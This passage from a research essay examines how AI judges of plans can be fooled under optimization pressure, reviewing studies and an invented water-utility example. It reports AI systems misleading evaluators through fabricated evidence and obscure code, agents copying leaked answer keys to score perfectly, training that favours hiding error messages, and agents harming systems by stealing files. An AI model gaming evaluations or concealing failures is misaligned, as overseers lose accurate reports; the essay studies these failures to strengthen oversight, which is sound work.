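Wahi found a milder effect of the same kind in a judge of code quality. After four rounds of rewriting the judge's rubric, its agreement with reference scores was slightly lower than at the start. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged, then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Most of the reference scores came from another model that engineers had calibrated against human ratings, so these figures partly measure agreement between models. Writing reasons first is also a weaker safeguard than committing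 to an independent answer, because the candidate's text can still influence the reasons.

### Human judges

The earlier evidence for this failure came from human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to imitate human ratings and a language model is then trained to score well on it. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program.

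For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model built on careful ratings of such arguments and another on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they gave the reward for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Paid evaluators then checked answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program.

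| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the model was trained, while the correctness of its answers barely changed. In the worst case, evaluators judged answers less accurately than a coin toss would. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy.

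When the untrained model argued for a wrong answer, its argument often revealed the error, for example by switching partway from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model kept its argument consistent and made up more believable evidence. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

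Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the true answers. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The study's models are old and small, and the evaluators had only a few minutes, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a plan would mislead an expert with a week to study it. But they show that a designer who spot-checks a few winning proposals can be fooled by the same features that fooled the judge.

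### Arguments about values

Judging a plan is very different from checking arithmetic, because it involves questions such as how to weigh a utility's gain against its neighbors' loss. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model on arguments about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight versions of an argument from one of five assigned ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. It then compared every pair in both orders, and the versions it preferred earned more reward.

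Training taught the model a way of sounding decisive that worked for any position, and this style spread under all five frameworks. The model used "must" and "should" much more often and made fewer concessions with words like "though" and "even if". Of the stylistic features measured, 86% moved in the same direction across the frameworks. Meanwhile, Kantian vocabulary became rarer in the arguments that were supposed to be Kantian.

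Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the trained model on other tasks. Its verdicts on ambiguous moral choices became more consistent, with swapping the order of the options changing them in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. The other results don't suggest better judgment. The model accepted a user's slanted framing of a situation more often (7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%), matched fables to their morals less accurately (53.4%, down from 56.5%), and sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before.

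Before training, the judge agreed with human raters on 78.5% of the pairs of human-written arguments where it gave the same verdict in both orders. Training hardly changed this accuracy, though the judge gave contradictory verdicts more often. Its good score on unoptimized arguments therefore did not predict which style the training would reward. The study covers one small model that judged itself, with one run per setup, and no people rated the trained model's arguments. The drop in accuracy is also small, so the evidence that the style spread is stronger than the evidence that the model's judgment got worse.

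### Persuasiveness and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain talked with language models about political issues. The experiments measured how far the models changed people's opinions and checked whether 466,769 of the models' factual claims were true. One arm used a form of best-of-N selection, in which a reward model trained to predict changes of opinion picked each reply from at least 12 candidates.

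With open models, this selection moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The persuasion gain was much smaller for commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike. Changing the instructions had a larger effect on accuracy. When told to persuade with facts and evidence, a 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

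Being false did not seem to make claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, persuasion correlated with the total number of claims, and after the researchers controlled for that number, inaccurate claims were not associated with any additional persuasion. The falsehoods look like a by-product of including more specifics. A judge that scores detailed proposals higher could encourage falsehoods in the same way, even if it never prefers a false statement to a true one.

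These models were used to persuade the public, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a judge reading plans. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a human reader is immune. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them 5.9 points more.

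### Keeping the answer key hidden and correct

This test works only if the judge can't see the answer key. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents that could read files found saved results from previous evaluations, copied the expected answers, and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract reviews. The same system scored 68.1% in a clean workspace with no file access. A badly written case exposed the copying, because its "correct" answer was to flag an ordinary period as a serious violation. No honest reviewer would give that answer, so a perfect score meant the agents had seen the key. Wahi now deliberately includes cases that can't be passed honestly, to detect copying.

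Errors in the answer key can do more damage than leaks. In one case, a software bug labeled some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge marked this as a mistake, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In another case, the optimizer replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable and the software gave every item a default rating of 3, yet the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

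A judge tuned on a small test set can seem more accurate than it is. Wahi tuned one judge to 80% exact agreement on 15 collections of code, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54. A designer should keep some cases out of the tuning and use them only for the final measurement.

### From answer keys to plans

A judge that fails this test is a poor candidate for rating plans. If selection can fill the set of answers it accepts with wrong arithmetic, there is little reason to expect it to reject a well-written description of a bad plan, where errors are harder to check. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a judge might pass by being able to do the math and still miss a plan's effect on neighboring farms.

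The measurements are also less meaningful for plans. A plan isn't simply right or wrong, so the designer has to choose a cutoff, such as being worse than doing nothing, before measuring a false-positive rate. The ceiling on the gap can't be used either, because nobody knows what share of the proposals are good.

With plans, the judge would first commit to a forecast rather than an answer. In the invented water example, it would receive only the bare facts of Plan B, such as where the wells go and how much they pump, and write down the effects it expects on everyone nearby. It would read the proposer's description only after that. If the judge had forecast a loss to the farms and the description didn't mention them, the omission would stand out.

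Zhou's experiments did not test this extrapolation. They used answers that a program could compare exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work. Two forecasts rarely match word for word, so something has to decide whether they agree, and a persuasive description could lead the judge to abandon its own forecast at that step. Someone other than the proposer also has to supply the bare facts, or at least check them, because a proposer could leave out the pumping rate.

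Selecting from many plans creates a further difficulty that the math problems don't have. A judge that can solve a math problem will reject every wrong answer to it, however many the model writes, but plans for the same task can each go wrong in a different way. If a judge's forecast misses the serious harm in 5% of bad plans, and a pool contains 50 bad plans whose harms are unrelated, the chance that it misses at least one is about 92%, and any plan it misses will look better than it is. Forecasting first would still remove most of the bad plans, but the remaining ones would be those whose harms the judge is worst at foreseeing.

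The remedy applies most directly to the parts of a plan that have a computable answer. For example, an engineer can calculate how far a given pumping rate will lower the water table and record the figure before anyone reads the proposal. There is no similar calculation for how much that drop should count against the utility's gain.

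## Comparing approved proposals with their results

A plan has no answer key, but carrying it out produces results, which allow a second test of a judge. The designer records the judge's scores for a set of proposals, carries out a random sample of them, has someone score the results, and compares the two sets of scores. The test is slow and expensive, and before 2025 researchers had usually carried out only one or two AI-generated ideas at a time.

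### Research ideas before and after execution

The largest test of this kind grew out of a study of research ideas that had not yet been carried out. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers to each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. About 95% were duplicates, and the same model ranked the remaining 200 or so per topic by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked AI ideas were therefore the result of best-of-N selection by a language-model judge. For another group of AI ideas, a member of the study team made the selection by hand.

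A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 experts scored them without knowing where they came from. On a 1-to-10 scale, the experts gave the top-ranked AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with their scores for feasibility (0.10).

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without being told its source. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

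| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. On each measure, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before execution and lower afterwards. It is unclear whether the human ideas were really better, because none of the differences after execution is statistically significant when each idea counts once. Three are significant if every review counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.

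The early scores were also little help in picking individual ideas. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after execution was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 overall and −0.32 for excitement. Among the human ideas, it was 0.02 for effectiveness. With so few ideas, even −0.32 could easily be chance, but these results give no evidence that the experts could tell which ideas would work.

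### What the first reviewers missed

Many of the first reviewers had scored the ideas assuming they would work. One wrote that an idea's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out." Once the experiments had been run, reviewers could see, for example, that an elaborate method for making a model respond with empathy hardly beat a basic empathy prompt.

They also raised objections that the first reviewers could have made from the text alone but almost entirely overlooked, such as weak comparisons and high computing costs. So the gap came partly from problems nobody could have predicted and partly from reading the proposals too generously.

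Human experts gave all of these scores, so the study is evidence about judging plans from text, not specifically about language-model judges. The 2024 study suggests that the language models of the time would not have done better. Si and colleagues asked several models to separate the ideas that experts had placed in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. The best model was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time on a similar test. A current model may match the experts more closely, but that is of limited use if the experts' scores don't predict results.

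### Other explanations for the fall

Regression to the mean is one possible explanation. A high score is partly luck, so a second score will usually be closer to the average. By chance, the AI ideas the researchers carried out had scored unusually well for expected effectiveness, at 6.00 compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the earlier study. The human ideas they carried out had scored 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. If these differences were entirely luck, they would account for 0.7 to 0.8 points of the extra fall of 1.83. By the same calculation, luck would account for less than half of the extra fall on every measure, and at most a tenth on novelty.

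The optimizer's curse doesn't directly apply, because nobody used the experts' scores to decide which ideas to carry out. But the language model that ranked the AI ideas may have given higher rankings for the same features that the experts favored. Selecting ideas by those rankings would then have inflated the experts' scores too. That inflation would be an example of the problem being tested, not an alternative explanation.

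Si and colleagues allowed changes to experimental details during execution but not to the proposed method, and checked every change. The human ideas had 2.9 changes on average and the AI ideas 3.1. For six AI ideas, the researchers replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. In one case, the plan to recruit native speakers had been a major reason for the idea's high excitement score, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Leaving out all six ideas made the extra fall in the AI ideas' scores slightly larger, so the replaced evaluations don't explain it. The replacements can also be seen as failures of the proposals, since promising an evaluation that is too expensive to carry out can still raise a proposal's score.

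The researchers also spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours on average compared with 113. They may have tried less hard, but reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Stricter standards for finished papers probably lowered scores as well, but they applied to both groups.

The study covers only prompting research and ideas from a 2024 model. The final scores are also partly judgments of text, because the reviewers read a paper about the experiments, though they could check it against real results and code.

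### Trained plans that nobody carried out

Goel and colleagues used a rubric to train a model to write research plans, but the plans have not been tested by their results. Experts rated the trained model's plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. In 73% of comparisons, they also predicted that the trained model's plan would produce better research results.

The trained plans' lead of 0.58 points is smaller than the 1.17-point lead in expected effectiveness that the AI ideas lost when they were executed. The scales and comparisons differ, so this doesn't show that the trained plans' lead would disappear too. But the trained plans did worse than the originals on feasibility and on how clear they were to execute, and executing them would expose those weaknesses.

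Goel and colleagues checked the training grader against a stronger model, comparing their scores on each of seven guidelines. The training grader's scores for efficiency in cost and effort rose during training, while the stronger model's scores fell. This kind of comparison is an inexpensive way to catch some problems, but it depends on the stronger grader being right. A panel of three leading models agreed only modestly with the human experts, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues also point out that a company training the most capable model has no stronger model and would need human experts instead.

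*PaperGym* doesn't compare plans with their results, because Wang and colleagues used only language models to score the plans from their own training method, including for "execution quality."

*Scientist World* (2026) comes closer to testing whether training improves results. For each of ten papers, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out one idea from an untrained model, one from the same model after training on examples, and one after further reinforcement learning. The average result improved at each stage, though not for every paper. Training can therefore improve how well ideas work as well as how well they read. The test was small, and the method only suits plans that software can carry out and measure.

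### Public works and their promised costs

Governments have long chosen projects based on written forecasts, which have often been inaccurate. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared inflation-adjusted forecast and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Actual costs were higher than forecast in 86% of projects, and 28% higher on average. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) reports that forecasts for public investments overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200% on average, depending on the type of investment.

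Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest mistakes would produce overestimates as well as underestimates of cost. Since most estimates were too low, they concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, which they also called lying. They said promoters routinely leave out costs and risks, such as environmental and safety work, and introduce them once the project is under way. They acknowledged that they had not conclusively proved this, because that would require asking many forecasters and promoters about their intentions.

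They also speculated that roads did better because much American highway money is distributed by formula. A road department with a fixed budget would then have less reason to make a project look cheap than a rail promoter trying to win a vote. If they are right, competition for approval makes forecasts less accurate, just as optimization pressure can make an AI proposer's descriptions less accurate.

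*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) replied that selection alone could produce the same pattern, even with unbiased forecasts. This is the optimizer's curse again. Suppose three projects would each cost 100, and their forecasts are unbiased with a standard deviation of 20. A government that builds the one with the lowest forecast will have an overrun seven times out of eight. The average winning forecast will be about 83, so the true cost will be about 20% higher than forecast.

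Frequent one-sided overruns are therefore not enough to show that anyone lied. But the invented case exaggerates the effect of selection, because real projects differ in cost and the one with the lowest forecast is often actually cheaper. Misrepresentation could also contribute to overruns. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues cite earlier research on a small number of urban rail projects that found intentional deception. We can't tell from the overruns alone how much selection and misrepresentation each contribute.

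### Running an audit

Unlike governments, the designer of a judge can separate these causes by carrying out some proposals regardless of their scores. If a random sample of all proposals does worse than the judge predicted, selection can't be the reason, so the judge must be overrating proposals in general. A separate random sample of the winners shows how much selection adds to the overrating. The audit can show that the scores are too high, but not whether the cause is honest optimism or deception.

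On the day of the decision, the designer should record each proposal, its score, and what will be measured and when. Some promoters object that early forecasts are bound to be rough and that projects change. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues answer that the decision was based on the forecast available at the time. If the proposal left out a safety feature and this later adds to the cost, the audit should count the increase against the original proposal.

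The measurements must include effects that the description doesn't mention. For Plan B in the invented water example, this means measuring the water level under the farms as well as the water the utility gains. It helps to have the judge predict these quantities directly, because a score of 8 may mean one thing for a plan and another for its results. The people measuring shouldn't know the judge's scores, and the people doing the work should log every change they make.

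An audit should also count an unworkable plan as a bad result. Otherwise the worst proposals drop out of the sample and the judge looks more accurate than it is. In the execution study, 66 researchers started and 43 finished. Most of the others left for personal reasons, but one stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and Si and colleagues excluded that project.

A fairly small sample is enough to find a large average gap, but not to rule out rare disasters. If 20 randomly chosen plans all turn out acceptably, the true rate of disasters could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Larger samples are expensive. The 43 projects in the execution study took about 4,400 hours of work. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, that came to about $114,000 in wages and bonuses, not counting the cost of computing and reviews.

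### When results come too late or can't be undone

Some results take years to appear. The utility might not know for a decade how far its wells have lowered the water table, and it will have chosen its next fifty plans long before then. It can measure the water level after the first month and the first year, but it should choose these dates in advance so that nobody can pick the most flattering one. Early measurements can miss slow damage, so the utility should treat good early results as provisional.

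Evaluators can also test the judge on old proposals whose results are known, such as past engineering plans or environmental assessments, showing it only the information available when the decision was made. Even then, a language model's training data may include the outcome of a well-known project, so obscure projects make a better test. The old proposals also weren't written to win this judge's approval, so it may do better on them than on proposals selected for its high ratings or written by a model trained to get them.

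Irreversible plans are harder to check this way, because nobody should cause permanent damage to find out whether a judge would have foreseen it. Goel and colleagues raise a similar concern about learning by trial and error in medicine, where flawed plans could do harm. The utility could drill one well, pump at a low rate, and stop if the water under the farms falls below a fixed level. But even if the water table could recover from one well, it might not recover from ten.

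If even a small trial is too risky, the utility has only the judge's record on reversible plans. A judge that has correctly predicted the results of forty leak repairs has shown that it can assess leak repairs, but the utility would still need someone to investigate the groundwater before it approved the wells.

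## Choosing what the judge reads besides the proposal

In the invented water example, the judge picked Plan B because nothing it read mentioned the farms. A more capable judge would have lacked the same information. Suppose a hundred utilities propose the same wells with the same description, and at ten of the sites farms draw on the same aquifer, the underground layer that holds the water. The wells are worth 9 at ninety sites and −4 at the other ten. A judge that reads only the description has no basis for rating the sites differently, so it can do no better than give them all the average, 7.7, which still beats Plan A's 6. A better judge may estimate the share of bad sites more accurately, but it can't identify them from the description.

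This limit is an instance of the data-processing inequality from information theory. Processing a message can't add information about the world that the message didn't carry. A judge has some background knowledge, but it rarely includes who pumps water next to a particular well.

Ordinary accuracy figures can hide the problem. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the work of a simulated customer-support agent, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. For four types of fault, the agent's final reply was identical to the reply in a faultless run. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching faultless runs exactly as often. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 faultless runs. A smaller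 model given the same record flagged every faultless run, so the judge also has to be capable enough to use what it reads.

A fact missing from a plan's description might be in site data such as maps and measurements, in the instructions and permits the plan must follow, in logs of past operations, or in the source documents the description summarizes. These are an independent check only if the proposer didn't write them.

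### The same judges with and without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much such material matters on seven public benchmarks. They compared a "blind" judge, which read a piece of AI-written text, with an "informed" judge, the same model with the same instructions, which also read the material the text had to respect. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give a cost. The blind judge found nothing wrong with this cautious answer in three attempts. The informed judge flagged it because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

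The cleanest comparison used 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a source document. Kumar and colleagues scored three judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, the lowest score with the document was still 0.19 higher than the best score without it.

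Blind judges were often too suspicious. On news summaries, the blind judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences. With the article, the judge flagged only 31% of them, but it also caught slightly fewer of the real errors. The source helped much less in some settings, such as summaries of long documents, where balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge couldn't make use of a source that long. This is a concern for plans, because their supporting studies can run to hundreds of pages.

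All three researchers work for the company Hosho. They wrote down their predictions before the runs, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them. Most of the precise numerical predictions failed, but the advantage of informed judges on the 1,100 claims was among those that held. None of the benchmarks involved plans.

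### Acting on a blind judge's comments

Kumar and colleagues also had models revise their own work using the judge's comments. The main test used 1,080 answers to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length and format.

| Feedback before one revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Before any revision) | 84% |
| Blind judge's comments | 70% |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
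| Informed judge's comments | 88% |
| Exact list of failed requirements | 90% |

Revising in response to the blind judge's comments fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. In a smaller run with three rounds, the share of requirements met fell after each round, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

This blind judge saw neither the task nor the requirements, which is harsher than most real setups. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's request with the requirements removed, and the share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points. The result was weaker on other tasks. On factual questions, correct answers fell from 77% to 73%, but they also fell to 74% when the model was only told to revise.

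A similar loop could damage a good plan. Suppose a draft in the invented example limits pumping in dry months because the utility's permit requires it. A judge that hasn't read the permit may criticize the limit as a needless loss of water, and the proposer may then remove it.

### Which material, and how much of it

On 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which averaged 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the test did not meet its success criterion.

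This shortcut works well for catching claims that contradict the source, but it probably won't catch omissions. Plan B's description makes claims about yield and drought, so the nearest passages would cover pumping tests and rainfall, not the neighbors' wells. To catch an omission, the designer has to choose passages based on what the plan will do rather than what its description mentions.

Including too much is fairly safe. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors the judge found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Giving the judge the wrong source did more harm. The judge then raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one, so giving it a map of the wrong aquifer could be worse than giving it no map.

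Showing the judge a good example of the expected output can also make it less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a correct human-written summary along with the news article, balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge seemed to compare sentences with the human summary instead of the article, and it flagged true sentences whose content the human summary had left out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. But there are many acceptable ways to supply a town with water, so an earlier approved plan would probably also make the judge mark down anything different.

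*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found that judges given a record with a gap missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. Two of the four judges caught most or all of those faults again when they were warned that the record was incomplete or told to give it less authority, but their false alarms also returned.

One way to stop a judge from relying on the easiest document is to give the proposal and the independent material to separate judges. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) tried this in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, using AI agents that had harmed the systems they worked in, for example by stealing files. One judge read the record of what the agent did and said. Another, using the same model, could only inspect the state of the system afterwards. In two test environments with 66 harms in total, the first judge caught 53% of the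 harms, and at least one of the two judges caught 94%. A single judge with both kinds of evidence missed more harms than the one that saw only the system's state. On a third test set, the judge with both kinds of evidence also made about half as many checks.

The second judge raised more false alarms on that third set, flagging 14 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the judge that read the record. The samples are small, and these researchers also work for a company. A plan has no resulting state to inspect until somebody carries it out, so site data is only a rough equivalent.

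### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

If ratings also train the proposer, the proposer can exploit whatever the judge can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes this problem for human evaluators. In its model, the AI system sees the whole situation, while the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the behavior by its expected value under that belief. Training on these ratings favors the behavior with the highest apparent value, even if another has a higher true value.

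Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained behavior with the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation means that the trained behavior has a higher apparent value and a larger average overestimate.
- Overjustification means that the trained behavior reduces the average underestimate but has a lower true value. A doctoral student does this by spending a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

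They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if training settles on behavior that isn't truly best and the truly best behavior doesn't look best to the evaluator. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

In their numerical example, an AI assistant installs a driver and then tries to install a second program, an installation that succeeds half the time. Success is worth 11 and a visible failure is worth −4. The assistant can suppress error messages, which lowers the value of a failure to −5 because the user dislikes hidden failures. If the second program doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure (−5) or never tried (1), so it rates the result at the average, −2.

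| | Success | Failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors shown, true and apparent value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Errors hidden, true value | 11 | −5 | 3.0 |
| Errors hidden, apparent value | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |

Training selects for hiding errors because it looks better to the evaluator, even though it is worse. The evaluator overestimates the value of hiding errors by 1.5 on average, compared with 0 for showing them, so this is deceptive inflation. Showing errors would look better only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

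Too much suspicion causes the other failure. Suppose the second installation works only one time in ten and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best choice is to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. The evaluator correctly values an open attempt at the second installation at −2.5, so training selects the attempt even though it will probably fail.

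One fix is to model what the evaluator believed and correct the ratings for it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach further in theory. In the tests by Lang and colleagues, correcting the ratings this way led to the best behavior in three of four cases. It failed in the case in the table, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The ratings therefore aren't enough to work out how much the user minds the suppression.

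These are toy examples with simulated evaluators who calculate expected values exactly. The model also leaves out AI systems that tell the evaluator what happened. A proposer writes the description, so it has more control over what the judge sees than the assistant has over its log.

### What Plan B's judge would need

Leaving out the farms is deceptive inflation, because it makes Plan B look worth 9 when it is worth −4. Plan A is worth 6, as it appears to be. Suppose the invented utility responds by having the judge deduct 3.9 from any plan that doesn't mention the neighbors, as if there were a 30% chance of a hidden loss of 13. Plan A's rating drops to 2.1, so its proposer adds a groundwater study costing 2 to prove that repairing leaks harms nobody. The plan is now rated 4 and worth 4. This is overjustification, because the utility pays for a study it didn't need. Plan B's proposer still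 doesn't mention the neighbors, and Plan B wins with a rating of 5.1.

General suspicion can't separate the two plans, but material about the site can. In the invented case, the judge would need the following.

| Material | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Engineering drawings | Where the wells go, how deep they are and how much they pump |
| Geological survey | That the aquifer extends under the farms |
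| Register of private wells | That the farms pump from the same aquifer |
| Water-level logs | How low the water already falls in dry years |
| The utility's instructions and permit | That losses to neighbors count, and any limit on lowering the water table |

The first three matter most together. Without the drawings, the judge doesn't know how much water the plan takes. Without the survey or the register, it has no reason to connect that water with the farms. The judge also needs instructions to look for such effects, because it might notice the farms and still treat them as someone else's responsibility. Mohammadi's judge did worse when it had every step but only had to assess the reply.

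All of this describes the site as it is now, so the judge would still need a forecast of how far the water will fall. *RLHS* (2025) notes that Lang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover consequences that people mispredict.

### Who chooses the material

That list was easy to write because we already knew the harm from the example. A designer who hasn't thought of the farms has no reason to include a register of private wells. The proposer is often better placed to know what matters, since it chose the well sites and may have studied the aquifer to choose them. But if it also chooses the documents, selection favors some documents over others, just as it favors some wording, and drafts that attach the register lose to drafts that don't.

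Someone other than the proposer should therefore choose the material for each type of project before seeing any proposals. The proposer can add documents but not remove them. A fixed list will still have gaps, and a large N or long training will favor plans whose harms the list doesn't cover. If the list covers groundwater but not the river, a plan that drains the river will look harmless. When an audit of winning plans finds an unexpected harm, the designer should add to the list the document that would have revealed it.

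The judge could also search for evidence itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such systems, recommends this when the text a judge receives lacks the decisive facts. A judge with access to public records could look up everyone who pumps water near the proposed wells. This widens the search beyond the designer's list, but the judge still has to think of looking, and the records have to exist.

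The proposer may also lack information about the farms. When Kumar and colleagues had two models answer 500 questions, the models got 32% and 45% right without the relevant material and 93% and 95% right with it. If the utility never gave its proposer the well register, the omission may be unintentional, and giving the register to both the proposer and the judge could fix it.

If the proposer does have information the judge lacks, its activity log can show the judge where to look. If the log shows that the proposer opened the well register before choosing its sites, the judge can tell that the register is relevant, even if the proposer's description never mentions it. But the proposer may have learned about the farms in training, or worked out the harm without opening a file. The log would then contain no sign of this, and the judge would depend on the proposer to disclose it.

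## Judging predicted consequences instead of the proposal

Even with the geological survey and the well register, a judge still has to predict how far the water will fall under the farms while reading text shaped by selection to win its approval. The designer can instead use a separate world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, to forecast each plan's outcome without seeing the proposer's case for it. The judge then rates only the forecast.

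### From a plan to a rating

The procedure first reduces the plan to its actions, meaning who does what, where, when and how much. In the invented water example, Plan B might become "drill four wells at these coordinates and pump 3,000 cubic meters a day from May to September." This step removes the promised benefits and the paragraphs on drought security. The world model then uses the list of actions and the site data to predict quantities such as the water supplied, the cost, and the water level under neighboring land. The judge rates how good those results would be.

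If d is a plan's description and a is its list of actions, the original procedure picks the plan with the highest J(d). The new one picks the plan with the highest U(W(a)), where W(a) is the world model's forecast and U is the judge's rating of that forecast. The description doesn't appear in this formula, so two drafts with the same actions get the same rating however they are worded, and neither best-of-N selection nor training can favor persuasive wording. Having the judge forecast before it reads the description separates the two less strictly, because the judge still reads the description.

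The separation also requires the same actions to get the same forecast. A language model's forecasts vary from run to run, so a proposer that submits the same wells 100 times might get one that is too favorable by chance. The designer should make only one forecast for each distinct list of actions, or average several forecasts for it.

A language model that reduces a plan to its actions can misread the plan. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a simulator read written strategies and recorded which of the permitted actions each one contained. Two annotators checked each of 64 results. The simulator had recorded some actions in 46 of them, and at least one annotator rejected its reading in 12 of those. The model that wrote the strategies couldn't reliably tell which of two plans the simulator would score higher, which suggests that it wasn't simply tailoring its strategies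 to the simulator. But this is weak reassurance, because selecting high-scoring strategies can exploit a weakness in the simulator that the model can't identify.

### Foresight and hindsight

*RLHS* tests part of this procedure on AI assistants that advise customers. Ordinary feedback asks customers to rate the assistant right after the conversation. They have to guess how their decision will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that guess. The paper distinguishes two ways of valuing the conversation:

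- foresight value = the average of U(s, z) over the states s that the customer thinks likely
- hindsight value = the average of U(s, z) over the states s that a world model thinks likely

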